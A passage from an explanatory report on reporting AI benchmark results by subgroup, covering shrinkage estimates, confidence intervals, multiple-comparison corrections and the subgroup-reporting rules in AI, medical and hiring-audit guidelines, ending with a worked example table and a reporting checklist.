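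*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives a formula for the error in a single subgroup. If the subgroup's true accuracy lies a distance d from the average, the shrunken estimate has an expected squared error of

w²σ² + (1 − w)²d².

The shrunk score has a smaller error than the raw score, whose error is σ², only when d² is less than σ² × (1 + w)/(1 − w). For virology, this means d must be less than about 12 points. Shrinkage therefore improves the virology estimate if the model's true accuracy there is above about 67%, and makes it worse below that.

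If the subjects' true accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, only about one subject in 20 would be more than 12 points from the average. But a developer who removes hazardous biology from the training data could lower the model's virology accuracy far below that range.

Suppose the model's true accuracy in virology is 63.3% and a laboratory requires 70%. On repeated tests of 30 questions, the raw score would be below 70% about 71% of the time. The shrunken estimate, with the same weights, would be below 70% only about 9% of the time, because the model would have to get at least half the questions wrong. A laboratory that relied on the shrunken estimate would therefore nearly always approve this inadequate model. A laboratory that relied on the raw score would sometimes make the opposite mistake, rejecting a model with a true accuracy of 80% about 6% of the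 time.

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports that, in simulations of educational tests, heavy shrinkage improved the coverage of the intervals but increased the error of the estimates for extremely small subgroups that differed from the rest.

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where a drug may help most patients but fail in one subgroup. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated 1,000 trials of such a drug, each with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. The drug had no effect in one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients.

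| | Raw estimates | Shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Failing subgroup correctly ranked worst | 51% of trials | 63–67% |
| 95% interval for the failing subgroup contains the truth | 95% | 73–93% |
| 95% interval for whichever subgroup ranks worst contains the truth | 81% | 89–93% |

Shrinkage was better at finding the failing subgroup because it pulls back small subgroups that look bad by chance. But it also pulled the failing subgroup's result towards the benefit that everyone else received, which made it worse at measuring the failure. Auditors who only need to decide where to look next should therefore prefer the shrunken ranking, but they shouldn't rely on the shrunken estimate to judge how serious the problem is. The failing subgroup was fairly large, so shrinkage may help less in finding a subgroup with 3% of the data, like virology.

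Raw and shrunken estimates can differ widely, as they did in the GALLIUM trial. It compared two drug combinations in 1,202 patients with a type of lymphoma. Overall, the rate of disease worsening or death with the newer combination was 0.66 times the rate with the older one. Among low-risk patients, the raw ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm, but its interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. The shrunken estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the method and its assumptions, and all suggested benefit.

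Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrunken estimates alongside the standard ones. They also allow analysts to leave a subgroup unshrunken if they had a strong reason beforehand to expect it to differ, such as a biological marker linked to the drug's target. An author who knows that the developers removed hazardous biology from the training data has a similar reason to leave virology unshrunken.

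Printing both the raw and shrunken scores shows readers how much of each result comes from the other subjects. Shrinkage moves the law score by 1.6 points and the virology score by 11. If a laboratory requires 75%, law fails on both scores and the choice of method hardly matters. If it requires 70%, virology fails on the raw score and passes on the shrunken one, so the decision depends on an assumption about how similar the subjects are, which thirty questions are too few to test.

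### Rewarding more data

Only more virology questions can settle the matter, so a good reporting method should encourage authors to collect them. Himmelreich and colleagues require the same of fairness measures. A measure fails their requirement if collecting more data about a group is enough to make a model look less fair, or if discarding data is enough to make it look fairer.

Their example is the Kearns proposal, described earlier, to weight each gap by the group's share of the data. If a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall, the gap is 70 points. The weighted gap is 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 if it makes up 20%, so collecting more data from the group can make the same model look twenty times as unfair.

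Leaving out small subgroups has the same defect, because if the minimum is 50 questions, an author who suspects a weakness has a reason to stop at 49. A shrunken estimate also has this defect when the subgroup scores below average. The table shows what would happen if the invented model kept scoring 63.3% in virology as the test grew, with A and the overall accuracy unchanged.

| Virology questions | Wilson interval for the raw score | Weight on own score | Shrunken estimate |
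|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45.5–78.1% | 0.33 | 74.3% |
| 60 | 50.7–74.4% | 0.50 | 71.6% |
| 120 | 54.4–71.4% | 0.67 | 68.8% |
| 240 | 57.1–69.2% | 0.80 | 66.6% |
| 600 | 59.4–67.1% | 0.91 | 64.8% |

Writing 570 more questions would lower a developer's result by nearly 10 points if it were judged on the shrunken estimate, but raise it by 14 if it were judged on the lower end of the Wilson interval. The lower end is therefore the better criterion for deciding whether a model is good enough for a particular group, while the shrunken estimate is the better guide to the model's most likely accuracy.

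When a budget allows more testing, evaluators can focus it on the least certain results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a procedure that stops rerunning questions a model answers consistently and uses the remaining runs on those with mixed results. This makes reruns more efficient, but learning about virology in general still requires new questions.

Collecting more data about a group of people isn't always right, because it can intrude on their privacy. Himmelreich and colleagues accept privacy as a reason to stop collecting data, but not the wish to keep a good-looking fairness score.

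## What should a paper print, and what do current guidelines ask for?

Most guidelines for AI evaluation ask authors to show how uncertain their scores are, but give little advice on reporting results by subgroup. Medical researchers have argued about subgroups for longer, and their guidelines are stricter.

### Guidelines for AI evaluations

The NeurIPS conference requires authors to submit a checklist with their paper. It asks them to name the source of variation behind their error bars, such as random seeds or the split between training and test data, and to state whether each bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. It also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. The checklist has no question about subgroup sizes.

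The US government's guidance still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the draft asks for confidence intervals or standard errors and for suitably qualified claims. A later list of NIST announcements, which mentions an AI model released in August 2026, includes no final version.

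Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union finished a joint guide in July 2026, as Britain's institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It recommends that they report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart, like the Beta interval), and where possible use a power analysis to choose the number of questions. It doesn't cover interpreting the results, so it gives no advice on how to judge whether two subgroups differ.

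The network also gives advice that affects breakdowns indirectly, telling evaluators to measure the components of an ability separately and suggesting "worst-case statistics" for assessing risk. If the worst case is the lowest score among many small subgroups, it will on average understate that subgroup's true accuracy, so it needs the split-half check described earlier.

The network also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjusting and 20–30% for the final test. This protects against overfitting, but it would leave only 200 to 300 of the invented benchmark's 1,000 questions for the final test, including 40 to 60 in law and 6 to 9 in virology. With 36 right answers out of 50 in law, the Wilson interval would run from 58% to 83%, twice as wide as before. The network calls its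 percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. An evaluator could adjust prompts on questions from another source, or take the questions for adjusting only from the large subjects.

Canada's innovation department, ISED, is firmer about intervals, proposing in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that almost all evaluations should include them. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, which matches Wilson's formula.

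The department wrongly describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a new set of similar questions. It is a range for the model's true accuracy. A new score would vary more because it also depends on which questions are drawn, so the score on another 100 questions would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

ISED also suggests that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may give no reason to prefer the second model, because their intervals overlap. The conclusion is right for these scores, since McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125 even if the second model got right every question the first did and four more. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, as the comparison of law with history showed.

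### Requests for more subgroups

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed short standard documents about models, and breakdowns by group of people have been part of AI documentation since then. It recommended that developers report results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible, but let them choose the groups and the minimum number of items.

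In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organizations told NIST that its draft gave too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They asked NIST to recommend "disaggregated performance reporting by protected class" for AI systems in high-stakes areas such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare, and to require these breakdowns in new benchmarks for those areas. Their list of protected classes includes race, color, national origin, religion, sex, familial status and disability.

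The letter doesn't mention sample sizes. Even if each of the seven attributes had only two values, a test with 1,000 people would have fewer than eight people per combination on average. Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the sample needed. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% accuracy takes about 290 items per group for a single comparison, but about 550 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons.

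If a random sample would include too few people from a small group, evaluators can recruit more of them rather than refuse to report results for the group. Suppose a group makes up 3% of the population, and a model's true accuracy is 70% for that group and 80% for everyone else. A random sample would need about 5,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A sample of 290 people from the group and 290 others would give the same chance. The evaluators would then have to weight the results by population share to calculate overall accuracy.

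Some tests of discrimination avoid the problem of small groups. NFHA and the other signatories define disparate treatment as different outputs for identical inputs across protected classes. Evaluators can test a language model for this by changing only the detail in a prompt that reveals a person's group, such as a name. Every group then gets every question, so adding groups doesn't make any of them smaller, and evaluators can use paired tests. This approach doesn't measure whether a model works less well on data that come from different people, such as recordings of their speech.

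The signatories also want evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect disparities between protected classes. Evaluators can do this partly by reporting the minimum detectable difference. A benchmark that can reliably detect only gaps of 20 points or more between disabled and non-disabled people would meet a requirement to report results by group, but it would miss most of the harm that the breakdown is meant to find.

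### Stricter rules in medicine

Readers of clinical trials want to know whether a treatment works for people like them, so researchers are tempted to report many subgroups. *Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials* (Wang, Lagakos and colleagues, 2007) examined 97 trials published over a year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 59 that reported subgroup analyses, 40 did not make clear whether any were planned in advance. Only 16 of the 59 used interaction tests for all their subgroup analyses.

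In response, the journal adopted guidelines that require authors to state how many subgroup analyses they planned, how many they added after seeing the data, and how many they report. Authors should also discuss how the number of analyses affects the risk of false positives. To show that an effect differs between subgroups, they should use an interaction test where possible, and print each subgroup's estimate with its confidence interval. A subgroup result may appear in the abstract only if it comes from a planned analysis, concerns the trial's main outcome, and is interpreted in light of all the other planned subgroup analyses.

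Most of this applies directly to AI papers. For example, an abstract that reports a model's weakness in virology would break the last rule if the researchers found that weakness by looking for the lowest score.

More recent medical checklists cover AI itself. TRIPOD+AI (2024), for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, asks authors to report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", and to justify the size of their study. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and extends a 2015 checklist that asked authors to separate planned analyses of how accuracy varies from exploratory ones. Together, the two checklists cover most of what a breakdown of AI accuracy by subgroup needs, though neither sets a minimum number of people per subgroup.

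### New York's rule for small categories

New York City has a cutoff. Its Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit by an independent auditor. The audit compares groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group.

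Under rules from 2023, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then explain the omission and still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate. This is much better than dropping the row, because readers can combine the numbers with those from other audits.

A percentage is the wrong cutoff because precision depends on the number of people. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor is allowed to leave out a category with 1.9% of the data, even though its 1,900 people are more than enough for a precise estimate. With only 300 applicants, the auditor must include a category with 3% of the data, which is nine people.

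The rules don't require intervals or significance tests either. If the most-selected group's rate is 50% and the employer selects four of the nine applicants, their impact ratio is 0.89; if it selects three, the ratio is 0.67. US regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the decision about one applicant would move the ratio across that threshold.

### How far authors comply

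*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. It recommends that authors use such methods.

Test settings are often missing too. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt. These gaps sometimes reflect poor record-keeping rather than poor statistics, and the figure doesn't measure how often authors print intervals or subgroup sizes. But missing settings also matter for breakdowns, because a setting can lower scores in some subjects more than in others, as the text limit probably did in the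 Taiwanese examinations.

When developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports included none of these settings and the outside reports included 16.6%. Readers could rarely compare two sources, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

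Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. Ten raised or discussed the problem that a single score per benchmark doesn't show how specific a claim the results can support. The researchers' format therefore records which part of a benchmark each score comes from, such as algebra within a mathematics test.

No comparable survey seems to have counted how many AI papers print the number of items in each subgroup. Such a survey would be useful because readers can calculate most other statistics from the subgroup sizes.

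### A finished table

The table below contains what an author could print for the invented model.

| Subject | Correct / items | Accuracy | 95% interval | Difference from other subjects | p-value | Adjusted p-value | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 168 / 200 | 84.0% | 78.3–88.4% | +5.3 points | 0.10 | 0.59 | 83.4% |
| History | 162 / 200 | 81.0% | 75.0–85.8% | +1.5 | 0.64 | 1 | 80.8% |
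| Law | 144 / 200 | 72.0% | 65.4–77.8% | −9.8 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 73.6% |
| Physics | 123 / 150 | 82.0% | 75.1–87.3% | +2.6 | 0.47 | 1 | 81.6% |
| Medicine | 81 / 100 | 81.0% | 72.2–87.5% | +1.3 | 0.75 | 1 | 80.7% |
| Economics | 66 / 80 | 82.5% | 72.7–89.3% | +2.9 | 0.53 | 1 | 81.6% |
| Astronomy | 35 / 40 | 87.5% | 73.9–94.5% | +8.0 | 0.22 | 1 | 84.3% |
| Virology | 19 / 30 | 63.3% | 45.5–78.1% | −17.0 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 74.3% |
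| Total | 798 / 1,000 | 79.8% | 77.2–82.2% | | | | |

The adjusted p-values come from Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven and so on. An adjusted value cannot exceed 1 or be lower than the one before it. Readers can compare the adjusted values directly with 0.05.

A note under the table should give the details that the columns leave out:

> We ran the model once on each question. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which assume that questions are independent. Each p-value is from a test comparing one subject with the other seven combined, and the adjusted p-values use Holm's procedure for eight tests. We did not plan any of the comparisons in advance. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power ranges from 9 points for the largest subjects to 21 points for virology. The shrunken estimates move scores towards 79.8%, assuming a standard deviation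 of 6.2 points between subjects.

With Fisher's exact test, the adjusted p-value for virology would be about 0.24, so the conclusion is the same.

A paper could justify these three sentences:

- "Accuracy was 72.0% in law, 9.8 points lower than in the other seven subjects combined (adjusted p = 0.017)." The result survives the correction, and the sentence names the comparison. The interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 17 points, or from 0.3 to 19 if the author widens it to allow for eight comparisons, so the sentence shouldn't call the gap large.
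- "The model's accuracy varies by subject (p = 0.015, one test of all eight subjects)." The sentence doesn't claim to know which subjects differ.
- "The model answered 19 of 30 virology questions correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 46% to 78%." A reader who cares about virology learns that the test can't settle the question.

The same table doesn't support these three:

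- "The model is weakest in virology." Virology has the lowest score, but law has the lowest shrunken estimate, and the difference between virology and the other subjects is not significant after correction.
- "The model performs equally well in the remaining six subjects." None of them differed significantly from the rest, but the tests could reliably have found only gaps of 9 to 18 points.
- "The model has a weakness in legal reasoning." The law questions may simply be harder. The rival model's accuracy fell even further from biology to law.

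### What to report

Authors can cover most of what the guidelines ask for, and fill the gaps, with seven items:

1. The number of items and right answers in every subgroup, however small. Readers can use them to calculate intervals and to combine the results with those of other tests.
2. What each ± means. A standard deviation over five runs and a standard error for new questions can differ by a factor of nearly two, as they did for virology.
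3. A Wilson or Beta interval for each score, because the textbook interval fails for small subgroups and high scores. If several questions share a passage or a patient, the interval has to allow for that.
4. Which subgroups and comparisons the authors planned before they saw any scores. A comparison that they planned as their main question may not need correction, while one that they found by searching does. The network calls it best practice to write down and approve the planned analysis before testing begins. For a small team, a dated file in a public repository is enough.
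5. How many comparisons the authors made, including those they didn't publish. Readers need the number to correct the p-values themselves.
6. The minimum detectable difference for any comparison that was not significant. Without it, readers can't tell a small gap from a small test.
7. The result for each item, with its subgroup and any passage or patient it shares with other items. Counts alone don't allow paired tests, which can detect smaller gaps.

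Releasing item-level results can expose test questions or identify people. ISED advises evaluators to keep part of a benchmark private, because developers may train new models on published questions, deliberately or not. Authors can still publish an ID number, a subject and a score for each question without its text. For data about people, a file that shows six Hispanic women over 80 in one hospital could identify them, so researchers may have to restrict who can see it.

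### Cost and clutter

Most of this reporting takes little time. Apart from the plan, a short script can calculate every column in the finished table from the counts of right answers and questions, without running the model again. Evaluators who follow the network's guide already keep full logs, which contain the item-level results. More questions and repeated runs cost money, sometimes a lot, but an author can report a small test properly without making it larger.

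Clutter is a more serious objection. A paper that compares 20 models on 57 subjects has 1,140 scores, and a table with eight columns for each model would be unreadable. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) warn in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, that long, detailed documents can overwhelm readers and are harder to maintain. They suggest a clear structure that lets people skip what they don't need, or separate versions for different audiences.

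Some of the most useful information takes almost no space. All 20 models answer the same questions, so a single column can give the number of questions per subject for every model. A second column can give the largest possible margin of error. A limit of the Wilson interval lies 1.96 standard errors from the score, and the standard error is largest at an accuracy of 50%, so neither limit can be further from the score than

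1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.98 / √n.

A subgroup table can list the number of questions and the 95% margin of error beside each accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about 7 points for 200 questions and 18 points for 30, so readers can see that a 10-point dip in a 30-question subject may be noise. The main text then needs full statistics only for the differences it discusses, and the rest can go in an appendix or a data file.

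Extra columns can also mislead, because readers who see a raw score of 63.3% and a shrunken one of 74.3% may choose whichever suits them. Every version should include the counts. If space is short, an author should first drop the shrunken estimates, since they depend most on assumptions, then the adjusted p-values if the text makes no claims about differences.

Voluntary reporting also makes an author who prints a 33-point interval for virology look less certain than a competitor who prints only 63.3%, although both have the same evidence. Authors have less reason to worry about this if everyone has to print the interval. The template by Amironesei and Dunietz requires only a section identifying the model, and its section on evaluation is optional. But any interested party can write a "profile" that makes optional sections compulsory and adds new ones. A journal, a hospital or a government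 buyer could use a profile to require the number of items and an interval for every subgroup score.
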